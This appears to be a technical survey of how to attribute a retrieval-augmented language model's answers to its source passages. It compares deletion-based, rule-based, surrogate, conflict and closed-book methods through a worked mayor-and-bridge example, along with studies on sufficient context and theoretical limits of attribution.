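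For the mayor question, this search would delete C early on and stop because the answer changed. The user would learn that C was necessary but would not learn about {A, B}. To find that set, the search would have to continue by deleting pairs that don't include C. The tool can also search in the other direction, starting with an empty context and adding passages until the original answer appears. It would then report {A, C} or {B, C}, whichever it tried first.

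Rorseth and colleagues demonstrated the tool on three tennis questions with a version of Llama 2, and did not report benchmark scores. When the user asked how many times Novak Djokovic had been player of the year from 2010 to 2019, the tool picked out five documents, one for each year he won. When the user asked who was the best of three players, the model answered Roger Federer, and the tool traced this to a document that ranked players by matches won. Moving that document from first place to second changed the answer to Djokovic, so the order of the passages can matter even when the set does not change. An investigator who calculates v(S) should therefore keep the remaining passages in their original order.

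### Rules about presence and absence

A set of passages that produces the answer on its own may not do so when other passages are present. Suppose the context also held a passage E that wrongly named Holm as mayor when the bridge opened. The model might answer "Lund" with A and C alone but "Holm" when E is added. Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) address this in *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* by looking for rules that hold in every combination of the passages. A retention rule has the form "whenever these passages are present, the reply meets the condition", and an omission rule has the same form with "absent" in place of "present".

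The user chooses the condition, such as the reply naming Lund or recommending an unsafe medical treatment. In the original mayor example, the shortest retention rules for "Lund" are {A, C} and {B, C}, and the shortest omission rules for an answer other than "Lund" are {C} and {A, B}. If the misleading passage E were added, {A, C} would still be a sufficient set but would no longer give a valid retention rule.

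The search for retention rules starts with the full context and works down. If the answer fails for some set of passages, then no smaller set inside it can give a valid rule, so the search skips all of them. For the mayor question, it proceeds as follows:

1. It tests all four passages together and gets "Lund".
2. It tests the four sets of three. Only {A, B, D} fails, which rules out {A, B}, {A, D} and {B, D} without further tests.
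3. It tests the three remaining pairs. {A, C} and {B, C} succeed, and {C, D} fails.
4. Every single passage now belongs to some set that has failed, so the search ends.

This takes 8 calls instead of 16. On real questions with 10 passages, using GPT-5 Mini, Rorseth and colleagues needed about 500 calls to find all the retention rules, 250 for the omission rules and 750 for both, compared with 1,024 possible combinations. They consider 10 passages a practical limit for a direct search. For longer contexts, they suggest testing groups of passages and then splitting the groups that matter. In their illustration with 50 passages, group testing finds the two that together mislead the model in at most 78 calls.

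The main test of accuracy used 50 questions from HotpotQA, a collection whose questions should each require facts from two documents, and added three irrelevant documents to each pair. Keeping both required documents should give the right answer (a retention rule), and omitting either should prevent it (an omission rule). Results were similar for GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Nearly all the omission rules that the search found were expected, but it missed many other expected ones. It found nearly all the expected retention rules, along with many unexpected ones.

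The errors have the same cause. The models often answered correctly when they didn't have both documents, sometimes because an "irrelevant" document contained the missing fact. One question was whether the Beastie Boys or The Shins formed first. The Shins formed in 1996, and other documents mentioned Beastie Boys songs from before that year, so the models didn't need the document about the Beastie Boys. In other cases the models guessed, apparently from facts learned in training, despite instructions to reply "N/A". So the unexpected rules may correctly describe how the models behaved, and the expected rules may have been wrong about which documents the models needed.

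### Training a substitute model in advance

Someone who wants to explain thousands of answers may prefer to make most of the model calls up front. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) collect prompts and replies from a hosted model and use them to train a much smaller network, which needs only text. The network gives each prompt and reply pair a number called its energy, which is low for genuine pairs and high for mismatched ones.

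They then train a second network to select the prompt sentences that a chosen sentence of the reply relied on. A good selection is short and fits the reply well, and the remaining sentences fit the reply badly. For the mayor question, {A, C} and {B, C} would be equally good selections under a perfect energy model, so the network would have no basis for choosing between them.

Training the new method took 20,000 calls, and explaining each answer afterwards takes none. LIME, an older method that fits a linear formula to random deletions, used 1,000 calls per prompt in the comparison, so the new method uses fewer calls in total after 20 prompts.

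The new method was also less accurate than a text-only version of LIME in a test on biographies that models wrote from lists of facts. The test ran the model again with only the selected facts, then with only the remaining ones, and measured how strongly the original sentence followed from each new biography. A large gap between the two results means the selected facts mattered. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.108 with the new method, 0.131 with LIME and −0.244 with random selections. For Gemma-2-9B, the figures were 0.228, 0.250 and −0.283. LIME's lead was much larger when the test measured similarity of meaning instead. For Llama, LIME's gap was then 0.301, compared with 0.023 for the new method.

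The trained network explains a new answer without deleting anything from the answer's context. It can identify which sentences usually go with such an answer, but it provides no direct evidence about what this one relied on. Rezaee and colleagues therefore describe their method as observational rather than causal. It could help an investigator choose which deletions to try first.

The next table compares the number of calls the tests need for a context of 10 passages. It assumes one reply per prompt, so repeating each prompt 20 times to allow for random variation would multiply the number of calls by 20.

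| Method | Access | Calls for 10 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Text | 11 |
| C-LIME | Text | 50 to 100 |
| ContextCite | Probability of a fixed response | 32 to 256 in the tests, whatever the number of passages |
| Shapley value | Text; control of the model for the fastest version | 1,024 for exact scores, or about 9 per random order |
| RAGE | Text; internal activity if the user orders passages by attention | 11 or fewer if one passage is necessary, up to 1,024 otherwise |
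| Rules | Text | About 250 to 750 |
| Energy-based substitute | Text | 20,000 in advance, then none |

### Replacing and duplicating passages

Besides deleting passages, *CUE-R* (2026) replaces and duplicates them. It measures how these changes affect whether the answer is correct, how well the evidence supports it, how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and how the system visibly uses the retrieved passages.

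Replacement can reveal an influence that deletion misses. Suppose an investigator changes the year in A from 1932 to 1937, when Berg was mayor. If the model now answers "Berg", it must have responded to A, even though it would still have answered "Lund" with A deleted. If it still answers "Lund", the result is less clear, because the model may have processed both years and used the one in B. The replacement also creates a conflict that wasn't in the original context, and the model may use conflicting passages differently.

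Duplicating A instead of deleting it tests whether repetition affects the answer. The second copy adds no information, so a model that relies only on content should give the same answer with the same confidence. If the answer changes, the model may be treating repetition as extra support, or the longer context may have affected the answer in some other way.

*CUE-R* tested these changes on Qwen-3 8B and GPT-5.2, using questions that require several facts and 100 to 200 examples per condition. Removing or replacing a passage sharply reduced correctness and support. Duplicating one did less harm to the answers but still affected confidence and the visible use of passages.

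In a further test, removing two supporting passages together damaged the answers far more than removing either one. If both passages had been necessary, removing one would have done almost as much damage as removing both. The models could apparently often answer correctly with only one of the two, perhaps because the passages overlapped or because the models could guess the missing information. Leave-one-out would underestimate the importance of such passages, as it does with A and B.

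### Is a context with holes a fair test?

Deleting text can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to evidence. Suppose a passage mentions a town hall, then introduces a bridge in one sentence and says "It opened in 1932" in the next. Without the sentence about the bridge, "it" may seem to refer to the town hall. The model may then answer differently because the text has become confusing, even if it relied on nothing else in the deleted sentence.

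The problem is worse when a method deletes a lot at once. ContextCite keeps about half of the sentences on average, so an article of 98 sentences becomes about 49 disconnected ones. A model will rarely have encountered such text, and its behaviour on it may be a poor guide to how it handled the complete article. Whole documents are safer to remove, because a search engine could easily have returned nine documents instead of ten.

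One remedy is to limit the number of parts deleted at once, as C-LIME does, so that the text stays close to the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues cite earlier work in which this made scores more faithful. In their own test on news summaries, C-LIME clearly outperformed ordinary LIME with the same number of calls. But a method with this limit can miss backups. Deleting one passage at a time never reveals that A and B matter together, and deleting two at a time would fail if a third passage also gave the year.

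Deletion tests can also preserve the structure of the text. In tests with several documents, Cohen-Wang and colleagues kept a document's title as long as any of its sentences remained. They note that one could also replace the deleted text with a placeholder. Enouen and colleagues substitute blank filler tokens, which keep the remaining text in its original position. Both kinds of filler are themselves unusual inputs, and a visible note such as "passage removed" might lead the model to say that it lacks information.

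Rezaee and colleagues describe a similar problem with their trained network, which may judge incomplete prompts badly if it has mostly seen complete ones. They suggest sending some incomplete prompts to the hosted model during training and training the network on the replies. They found this step optional on standard tests but expect it to help in larger applications. The extra training makes the network better at predicting replies to incomplete prompts, but those prompts may still be unusual for the hosted model.

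Controls can help separate the effect of losing evidence from the effect of deleting any text at all. *CUE-R* includes a run with no retrieved passages, and concludes from it that the damage came from losing useful evidence rather than from general instability. Deleting an irrelevant passage of about the same length would be a more direct control. If removing the harvest festival passage also changes the answer "Lund", the model is sensitive to deletions in general, and a change after removing C is weaker evidence that C mattered.

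An investigator can also replace C with an unrelated passage of the same length, so that the context has no gap. If "Lund" disappears from the answer whether C is deleted, replaced with a placeholder or replaced with the unrelated passage, the most likely cause is the loss of C's content. If "Lund" disappears only with the placeholder, the placeholder itself probably caused the change.

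## Why does a correct answer reveal so little about its source?

A model can correctly answer "Lund" without reading the year in A or B, and the user sees the same word either way. The model may have learned the year, or the whole answer, in training. It may use only part of the evidence, like the model that takes the first name in C. It may guess, and since C lists only three mayors, a random choice from the list is right one time in three.

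A single answer can also combine these routes. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, looked at correct answers that models gave when the documents did not contain enough information, and sorted them by how the model might have succeeded. Three of their examples show the range:

- One question asks which of two bands has more members. A model that knows nothing about either band will be right half the time.
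- Another asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in a television series. The documents list the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the model must read the names and remember the role.
- A third asks who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The documents describe this as a video game and say that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but they do not connect the game to the Mickey Mouse series. The model can infer the connection from the title.

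### How often do models answer correctly without enough evidence?

Joren and colleagues call a context sufficient if someone could work out a plausible answer from it, even a false one, so a document with the wrong opening year can still make a context sufficient. Sufficiency in this sense depends on what the documents contain, whereas a minimal sufficient set depends on what the model does with them. For the model that takes the first name in C, {C} is a minimal sufficient set, but C alone is not a sufficient context because it doesn't mention the bridge.

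Gemini 1.5 Pro was used to label whether each context was sufficient to answer the question, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Several models from 2024 were then tested on three collections of questions. When the context was insufficient, the leading models still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time.

That range may be too high. On the examples with human labels, five models correctly answered only 4 to 12 of the 52 questions with insufficient context (7.7% to 23.1%). These questions were deliberately hard, which explains part of the gap. Gemini's errors as a judge may explain another part, because a model will often answer correctly when Gemini has wrongly labeled sufficient documents as insufficient.

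Joren and colleagues believe facts learned in training explain most of the correct answers. But many correct answers remained after they removed the questions a model could answer without documents, so the models must also have inferred, guessed or combined fragments.

Language models can answer without sufficient evidence in the documents even when instructed to decline. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* tested 12 open models with an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the documents provided insufficient evidence.

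The same paper tested whether a generated answer contains clues about the evidence behind it. It compared pairs of contexts, one sufficient and one not, and counted how often each method gave the sufficient one a higher score. Random scores would be right half the time. Four of the methods use the generated answer:

- One asks the model how likely its answer is to be correct.
- One checks whether the documents support the answer.
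- One generates several answers and measures how well they agree in meaning.
- One looks at the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

On questions about invented news events, these four methods scored between 0.503 and 0.520. No model could have memorised the events, so memory does not explain the low scores. The model was apparently just as confident when the documents lacked the answer as when they contained it. Across all six collections in the study, the methods averaged 0.562 to 0.647. The methods relied on a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

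Methods that used only the question and the documents, without an answer, worked better. On the invented news, the paper's own method scored 0.773, and GPT-6 Luna scored 0.676 when asked directly whether the evidence was sufficient. These methods can show whether the documents support an answer, but not whether the model used the documents.

They also need to consider the passages together, because neither A nor C supports "Lund" on its own. In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained one program to compare a proposed answer with each passage, then tried different ways of combining the results. Simple averaging scored 0.65 out of 1, while a method that also considered coverage and conflicts across the whole set scored 0.91.

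### Shortcuts through part of the evidence

Researchers studied shortcuts before today's large models existed. HotpotQA, the dataset that Rorseth and colleagues used to test their rules, gives each question eight distractor paragraphs and two that are meant to be necessary. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (2019), Min, Wallace and colleagues found that one paragraph was often enough to answer the question. One question asks for the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is supposed to learn from one paragraph that the reserve protects bonobos and from another what bonobos used to be called. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes an animal, so a reader can find the name there without reading about the reserve.

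Min and colleagues built a model that read each paragraph separately, so it could not combine them. It scored 67.1 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, when the best system scored 69.8. People could also answer without all the evidence. A group missing one of the two necessary paragraphs scored 82.1, compared with 87.4 for a group that saw all ten paragraphs.

They then examined 100 questions in which one paragraph should lead to the other. Only 27 required both paragraphs. Of the rest, 35 were easy because the distractors were weak, as with the bonobo, 26 included conditions that a reader could ignore, eight needed only one fact to begin with, and four had faulty answers. *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering* (2019) also reported HotpotQA questions for which its search system stopped after choosing one paragraph.

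Better distractors helped only temporarily. When Min and colleagues chose paragraphs that were likely to fool their model, its score fell from 67.1 to 46.8. After they trained it on similar distractors, its score rose back to 60.1, although the model still did not combine paragraphs.

Rorseth and colleagues found that recent models can also answer many of these questions when a necessary document is missing. Their success is harder to explain than that of the 2019 model, which had to copy its answer from a paragraph or reply yes or no, because newer models can also supply missing facts from their weights. Joren and colleagues found that GPT-4o answered 48.0% of their HotpotQA questions correctly with no documents. A cleaner test of shortcuts in recent models would use invented facts and withhold one of the necessary passages.

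Tests of evidence can contain shortcuts. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* found that counting shared words could pick out the sufficient context in 94.1% of its HotpotQA pairs. In another collection, counting the passages was enough in 89.1% of pairs. Someone who builds a test by deleting passages should therefore check that a program can't pass it by counting the passages that remain.

### What happens to the scores if the model remembers the year?

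Suppose the model in the mayor example learned in training that the bridge opened in 1932, but nothing about the town's mayors. It now answers "Lund" whenever C is present, so v(S) = 1 if S contains C and 0 otherwise. A and B never change the answer, so they score zero on every method.

The table compares this model with the original and two others. The guessing model combines the passages properly when it has the year, but picks one of the three mayors at random when it has only C. D scores zero throughout.

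| How the model gets from C to "Lund" | Leave-one-out: A and B, C | Shapley value: A and B, C | Linear fit: A and B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the year in A or B | 0 each, 1 | 1/6 each, 2/3 | 1/4 each, 3/4 |
| Reads the year if it can, otherwise guesses | 0 each, 1 | 1/9 each, 7/9 | 1/6 each, 5/6 |
| Remembers the year | 0 each, 1 | 0 each, 1 | 0 each, 1 |
| Takes the first name in C | 0 each, 1 | 0 each, 1 | 0 each, 1 |

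Every row has the same documents and answer but a different model. Leave-one-out gives identical scores for all four models. The other methods give A and B less credit when the model can sometimes guess the answer, and none when it has memorized the year.

The last two rows have the same scores, but only the model that remembers the bridge's opening year could also answer the earlier question about the town hall fire correctly, by reading the new date.

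A score of zero for passage A therefore doesn't show whether the passage is irrelevant, another passage repeats its fact, the model learned the fact in training, or a shortcut makes the fact unnecessary.

### An experiment with planted knowledge

Trinh and colleagues tested how attribution scores change when a model learns what its documents contain. They used 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity and two collections of text, and fine-tuned each model on only the first collection.

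For each question, the researchers gave the model three passages from each of the two collections. A search program found ten candidates in each collection, GPT-4o rated their relevance, and the researchers kept the best three. GPT-4o then combined the six passages, in shuffled order, into one readable document.

Without documents, Llama 3 8B answered 42.2% of the questions correctly before fine-tuning and 76.6% afterwards. Qwen3 8B rose from 53.8% to 96.8%. The researchers also tested Qwen3 32B.

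One comparison covered four attribution methods. ContextCite and AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, score passages by how deleting parts of the context changes the probability of the response. TracLLM also uses probabilities, but it repeatedly splits the context in half and keeps the most influential parts. TokenShapley compares the model's internal activity for the answer with its activity for each passage, so it needs more than black-box access.

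The first test used the models before fine-tuning. For the one, two or three passages that a method ranked highest, the researchers calculated two ratios:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only the top passages − accuracy with none) / (accuracy with all passages − accuracy with none)

necessity = (accuracy with all passages − accuracy without the top passages) / (accuracy with all passages − accuracy with none)

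For example, suppose a model gets 50% of questions right without documents and 80% with all of them. If it gets 65% with only the top passage, that passage's sufficiency is 15/30, or 0.5. If it gets 74% with everything except that passage, the passage's necessity is 6/30, or 0.2.

In seven of nine comparisons, TracLLM had the best combination of two measures: how much of the gain from the documents its top passages recovered on their own, and how much was lost when they were removed. For Qwen3 32B, its top three passages recovered the entire gain, but removing them lost only 44% of it, so the other three evidently supplied much of the same help.

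The second test compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after fine-tuning. Agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top-ranked passages. Two random orderings of six passages would score a little over 0.3 on average, so the lowest results are close to chance.

A measure of how necessary a passage is should change when the model learns what the passage contains, although Trinh and colleagues treat this instability as a failure. The three probability-based methods gave lower scores after fine-tuning, as they should if the model no longer needed the text. But fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, so a second model fine-tuned on unrelated text would show how much of the instability came from the planted facts.

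For the third test, the researchers used the scores to label each passage's source as "context" or "weights". Roughly speaking, a high score meant "context" and a low one meant "weights". They kept only questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without documents and the original model could not. The best result, from TokenShapley with Llama, was 52% correct, compared with 50% for random labels. Changing the cut-off between high and low scores did not help on the two smaller models.

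### Did the experiment measure what the models used?

In the third test, the correct label for a passage was "weights" if it came from the fine-tuning collection and "context" if it came from the second collection. But the model could see all six passages, so it could have read a passage from the fine-tuning collection instead of remembering it. It could also have ignored the passages from the second collection, because GPT-4o chose both groups to help with the same answer, which the model could now give without any documents.

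A perfect detector of what the model used would score 50% whether the model read all six passages or ignored them all. It would label all six "context" in the first case and "weights" in the second, and three labels would count as wrong either way. So the near-chance result shows that attribution scores do not reveal which passages the model trained on, but it leaves open whether they reveal which ones it used.

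The sufficiency and necessity ratios have a different weakness. Both divide by the accuracy that the documents add, so they become unstable when that gain is small. If documents raise accuracy from 70% to 72%, an error of one percentage point changes a ratio by 0.5. For Llama, all the ratios reported for ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM match multiples of one-eighth after rounding. This suggests that the documents helped Llama on few questions, or that the researchers rounded the accuracies heavily before dividing. If the net gain was eight questions, one question would change a ratio by 0.125, so small differences between the methods on Llama mean little.

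The comparison of rankings is the study's strongest evidence because it doesn't use these labels or ratios. An outsider can't assume that a passage's low score reflects the passage alone, because the same passage may score differently after the model's next update.

### Closed-book tests

If the model answers "Lund" without documents more often than guessing would explain, it can produce the answer from its weights. This doesn't show that it did so when it had the documents, because it could also have taken the answer from them.

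The model will often guess the answer to a yes-or-no question correctly, so an investigator can ask for the fact behind the answer instead. For the two bands, the investigator would ask how many members each one has.

A failed closed-book test is harder to interpret, because the model may decline to answer even though it knows the fact. In experiments by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro without documents declined every question in a set about changing facts, while GPT-4o declined 34.4%. With documents, Gemini declined 18.6%, and it correctly answered 41.2% of the questions for which the judge rated its documents insufficient. Some of those documents may have been better than the judge thought, or may have contained useful fragments. But Gemini's closed-book score of zero was a poor predictor of how well it could answer with incomplete evidence.

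The model may also know part of the answer. In the mayor example, a model that remembers only the opening year will fail the closed-book question because it doesn't know who the mayors were. Given the documents, it needs only C, but an investigator who saw it fail might conclude that it relied on all of them. Asking separately "When did the bridge open?" would reveal that it knew the year.

A model's recall also depends on how the prompt is worded. The model might fail to give the year when asked a short question but produce it when the prompt includes text about the bridge's designer, because the extra details resemble its training text. The investigator should therefore ask in several ways, request a best guess and try adding related text that doesn't contain the answer.

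If the model fails in all 20 independent closed-book runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14% (the 95% upper limit) because of random variation. The failures suggest that the model rarely produces the fact under those conditions, but they don't prove that the fact is absent from its weights.

### Invented and very recent facts

Invented facts are a stronger safeguard because the model can't have learned them in training. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 1,900 questions about fictional events. Without documents, the models got 1.7% to 4.0% right, which estimates how often they could guess the answer. With one relevant document, they got 53.2% to 72.6% right, so nearly all of these correct answers must have depended on the document. By contrast, Ross and colleagues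 note that the models in *CUE-R*, which used real facts, answered about 20% of the questions without evidence.

Testing models on invented facts rules out memory as the source of a correct answer, but other complications remain. Ross and colleagues also gave the models up to five documents, each enough on its own for GPT-4o to answer the question. Extra copies of one document made little difference, but documents of different kinds, such as a news story and a blog post, helped considerably. With five of these, Llama 3.1 8B improved from 72.6% to 87.8%. Its correct answers must usually have come from the documents, but they could not show which of the five it used.

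A good result on invented facts shows that the model can use documents, but not that it does so when it could answer from memory. It has to read the document to answer a question about a fictional bridge, but it might answer one about a famous bridge from memory.

A published test can also stop working, because developers may include its fictional documents in later training data. An investigator can avoid this by inventing new names and numbers for each test. Long random numbers are better than plausible names because they are harder to guess.

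Real events from after the model's training are more natural but less secure, because some recent facts are predictable. One example question from Joren and colleagues is whether there is a total eclipse in the United States this year, which an older astronomy text could answer. Similarly, if a mayor won re-election, a model might answer correctly by naming the mayor it knew from training. A company may also have updated the model or connected it to a search engine, so a closed-book test is still worthwhile.

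### Altered documents

An investigator can also change the year to 1937 in both A and B and see whether the answer becomes "Berg". Other details must fit the new year, because a model may reject it if the engineering survey still mentions an inspection of the finished bridge in 1934.

No single test distinguishes all the routes, but several together can rule some out. The table shows the expected results for five simple models that learned nothing about the town's mayors in training. Reversing the list in C puts Holm first without changing anyone's dates.

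| How the model answers | "When did the bridge open?" with no documents | Original question with C alone | A and B changed to 1937 | List in C reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the year in A or B | Doesn't know | Doesn't know, or guesses | Berg | Lund |
| Remembers 1932 and ignores other dates | 1932 | Lund | Lund | Lund |
| Remembers 1932 but follows a document that disagrees | 1932 | Lund | Berg | Lund |
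| Takes the first name in C | Doesn't know | Lund | Lund | Holm |
| Picks a name from C at random | Doesn't know | Any of the three | Any of the three | Any of the three |

We can check whether the model just takes the first name by reversing the list, and whether it picks at random by repeating the run. If the answer stays "Lund" after the year changes, and the reversed list shows that the model isn't just taking the first name, it probably answered from memory.

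"Berg" is more ambiguous, because a model might answer from memory when the documents agree with its memory and switch to the documents when they don't. In Abbas and colleagues' experiments, most of the clear results followed the altered text. This shows that the models could use the documents, but not that they had relied on them when the facts were unchanged.

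## Could more queries settle the matter, or does it take access to the weights?

Even if an investigator tried all 16 combinations of the four passages, and repeated each one until chance no longer mattered, some models that produce their answers in different ways would still give identical results.

### Models that no deletion can separate

Suppose two models both learned in training that Lund was mayor when the bridge opened. The first works out its answer from the passages and uses its memory only if they don't contain enough. The second ignores the passages and answers from memory.

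Both models answer "Lund" whichever passages the investigator deletes, because the first model supplies any missing information from memory. So v(S) = 1 for both models and all 16 sets.

Leave-one-out, the Shapley value and the linear fit all depend only on v(S), so they give every passage a score of 0 for both models. Another formula would not help, because it would use the same 16 numbers.

The same is true of two models that know nothing about the town, if one takes the year from A and uses B only as a backup, and the other does the reverse. Deleting text does not show which passage supplied the year.

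These examples prove that deletions can fail to separate two models, but deletions don't always fail. A real model may be less certain when it has only its memory. If deleting C lowers the probability of "Lund" from 99% to 80%, and deleting an irrelevant passage does not, then C affected the output. If the probability stays at 99%, the model may have ignored C, or it may have used C when it was present and answered just as confidently from memory when it wasn't.

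### What contradictory passages reveal

An investigator can tell the models in each pair apart by editing the passages. If A and B both give 1937, the model that reads the passages answers "Berg", and the one that always uses its memory still answers "Lund". If only A gives 1937, the model that starts with A answers "Berg", and the one that starts with B answers "Lund". These are conflict tests, because the edited text contradicts the model's memory or another passage.

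Their weakness, as with other altered documents, is that a model may treat conflicting sources differently from sources that agree. Brink and colleagues criticise earlier research on this ground, arguing that it confuses where an answer came from with how a model resolves a conflict.

Wording alone can reverse the result of a conflict test. Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, gave open models false statements about the colours of familiar things. Some prompts stated the claim with authority ("The grass is definitely purple") and others called it an unverified rumour. Qwen2.5-7B followed the false claim in 90% of cases when it was stated with authority and in 14% when it was called a rumour. An investigator who tried only one wording would conclude that the model relies on its context or that it relies on memory, depending on which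 wording they used. The model must have processed the statement in both versions, because the wording changed its answers.

Which source a model should use also depends on the task. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gives the example of a document that names the wrong director for a film. If the prompt includes "Based on this document", the model should name the director in the document, and if it includes "Based on your own knowledge", the model should name the one it learned in training. The paper also proposes that a model resists contradiction of a fact more strongly when the fact appeared often in training and when the training texts agreed about it. So a model might keep "Lund" because the bridge is famous and the new date looks like a mistake, even if it read the year in A when A was correct.

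The investigator could instead add a detail to A that contradicts nothing, changing "1932" to "14 May 1932", and then ask for the full date of the opening. If the model replies "14 May 1932" and can't give the day without A, it must have taken the day from A. But this still tests a different passage and a different question from the original ones.

### Models that no text can separate

Even unlimited edits would not be enough to tell some pairs of models apart. For example, a third model might first recall "Lund", then check whether the passages lead to a different name. If they do, it gives that name instead.

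| How the model answers | Any passages deleted | A and B changed to 1937 |
|---|---|---|
| Works out the name from the passages, and uses memory if it can't | Lund | Berg |
| Always uses memory | Lund | Lund |
| Recalls a name, and replaces it if the passages lead to another | Lund | Berg |

The models in the first and last rows give the same answer for every possible text. Both give the name the passages lead to, or the name from memory if the passages don't lead to one. But with the original passages, one model got "Lund" from C and the other got it from its weights.

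The same construction works for A and B. One model could take the year from A and use B as a backup. Another could take the year from B but switch to A's year if the two differ. The two models would always give the same answer, even though, with the original passages, the first would take the year from A and the second from B.

A model that checks the passages before answering can reasonably be said to rely on them too, since C took part either way, as a source for one model and a check for the other. The difference may not matter to a user, because both models will follow a corrected document. But it matters to someone who wants to know where the name came from, and no list of questions and answers contains that information.

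### How expensive are the queries?

Testing every subset of the passages is also impractical for long contexts. A context with n passages has 2^n subsets, so 50 passages have about 1.1 × 10^15. At a thousand calls per second, testing them all would take more than 35,000 years. Even a complete set of results would not be enough to tell the models above apart.

Finding one minimal sufficient set takes far fewer calls. An investigator can go through the passages in order, delete each one, and put it back only if the answer changes. In the original mayor example, where the model knows nothing about the town, deleting A leaves the answer as "Lund", so A stays out. Deleting B or C then changes the answer, so both go back. Deleting D has no effect, so the result after four calls is {B, C}. This method always works if adding passages never spoils a correct answer, but the order can affect which set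 it finds. Starting with B would have given {A, C}.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder, even for someone who knows what every passage contains. Suppose an answer requires a long list of facts and each passage states a few of them. The smallest sufficient set is then the smallest group of passages that covers the whole list. Finding that group is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

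An outsider may also need a huge number of queries to learn which sets of passages are enough for a correct answer. Suppose a model with 20 passages always answers correctly when it has 11 or more of them and never when it has nine or fewer. With exactly ten, it succeeds for at most one particular set. Only tests with ten passages can show whether that set exists, and there are 184,756 possible sets of ten. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that most statements depend on only a few sentences, so real answers are usually much easier to analyse.

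### Estimating every deletion at once

Leave-one-out needs one call for each part of the context, which means a lot of calls if the parts are single tokens in a long document. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate all the leave-one-out results with a number of calls that does not grow with the length of the prompt.

They replace the choice between keeping and deleting a token with something like a dimmer switch. Each token i has a setting w_i, where 0 means fully present and 1 means deleted. The function φ(w) measures the output at those settings, for example as the log probability of the original reply. For the mayor example, with one dimmer per passage and a score of 1 for "Lund", a simple version is:

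φ(w) = (1 − w_C)(1 − w_A w_B) = 1 − w_C − w_A w_B + w_A w_B w_C

The term −w_C is the effect of dimming C alone. The term −w_A w_B is a joint effect of A and B, and it is zero unless both are dimmed. Other functions can be written as a similar sum, called a Taylor expansion, which may have many more terms.

The method depends on an assumption called stability, which says that terms involving many dimmers at once are small. Let ‖T(r)‖ be the overall size of the terms of order r, meaning those that multiply r settings together. Stability requires that, for every B > 0 and every r ≥ 1:

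‖T(r)‖ ≤ α(B) / B^r

Here α(B) is a limit that should not grow with the length of the prompt. With B = 4, the limit becomes four times smaller at each order, so the algorithm can ignore all but the first few. It then works as follows:

1. It calculates φ and its gradient for the full prompt, which gives the first-order effect of every token exactly.
2. It chooses random directions in which to turn all the dimmers together, and calculates how the gradient changes along each one. Each calculation provides information about every token.
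3. It averages these results for each token, after discarding the most extreme values, to estimate the higher-order effects.
4. It picks out the tokens with the least reliable estimates and deletes those individually.

If ε is the acceptable error, the number of calls is at most proportional to √log(1/ε) / ε, so halving the error roughly doubles the calls. Liaw and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, no algorithm with the same kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses functions whose leave-one-out results are the diagonal entries of a large random matrix. Each call returns only the products of that matrix with two chosen lists of numbers, so a few calls leave much of the diagonal unknown.

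The saving applies mainly to very long prompts. With the constants in the proof, an error of 0.01 (as a fraction of α(4)) and 99% confidence would take more than 110,000 calls, so for a shorter prompt, deleting each token in turn would take fewer calls. Constants in such proofs are often much larger than necessary, but the experiment was too small to show how many calls the method needs in practice. It used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model, and 12 short passages, only one of which contained the answer. The researchers tested that passage directly and estimated the effects of the others. The estimated sizes of the terms fell over the first four orders, as stability requires. Liaw and colleagues call the experiments "extremely minimal" and say that direct deletion may be faster with so few passages.

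A customer of a hosted model could not run this algorithm, because it needs gradients, higher derivatives and the ability to reduce a token's influence inside the model's attention calculations, which control how much each token draws on the others. The lower bound still applies to customers, because each call to a plain interface returns less information than the proof allows. Even exact results would be leave-one-out scores, which are zero for A and B.

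### What the impossibility theorems cover

Other mathematical results concern the scores themselves. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied methods that give each feature of an input a score, such as an applicant's income in a model that decides on loans. Their main theorem covers methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the scores add up to the model's output for this input minus its average output over a set of comparison inputs, called the baseline.
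- A method is linear if, whenever the model simply adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on its own effect.

SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

Suppose a loan model uses only income, and it gives an applicant a score of 0.6 and the baseline applicants an average of 0.4. Completeness then fixes the attribution for income at 0.2, the difference between the two. But one model that fits these numbers might score the applicant slightly higher if they earned a little more, and another might score them slightly lower. The applicant can't tell from the 0.2 whether earning a little more would help.

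Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this can happen with any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Suppose someone uses the scores to decide whether a model has behaviour 0 or behaviour 1. Let specificity be the lowest chance of recognising a model with behaviour 0, and sensitivity the lowest chance of recognising one with behaviour 1. Then:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5, so the scores provide no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

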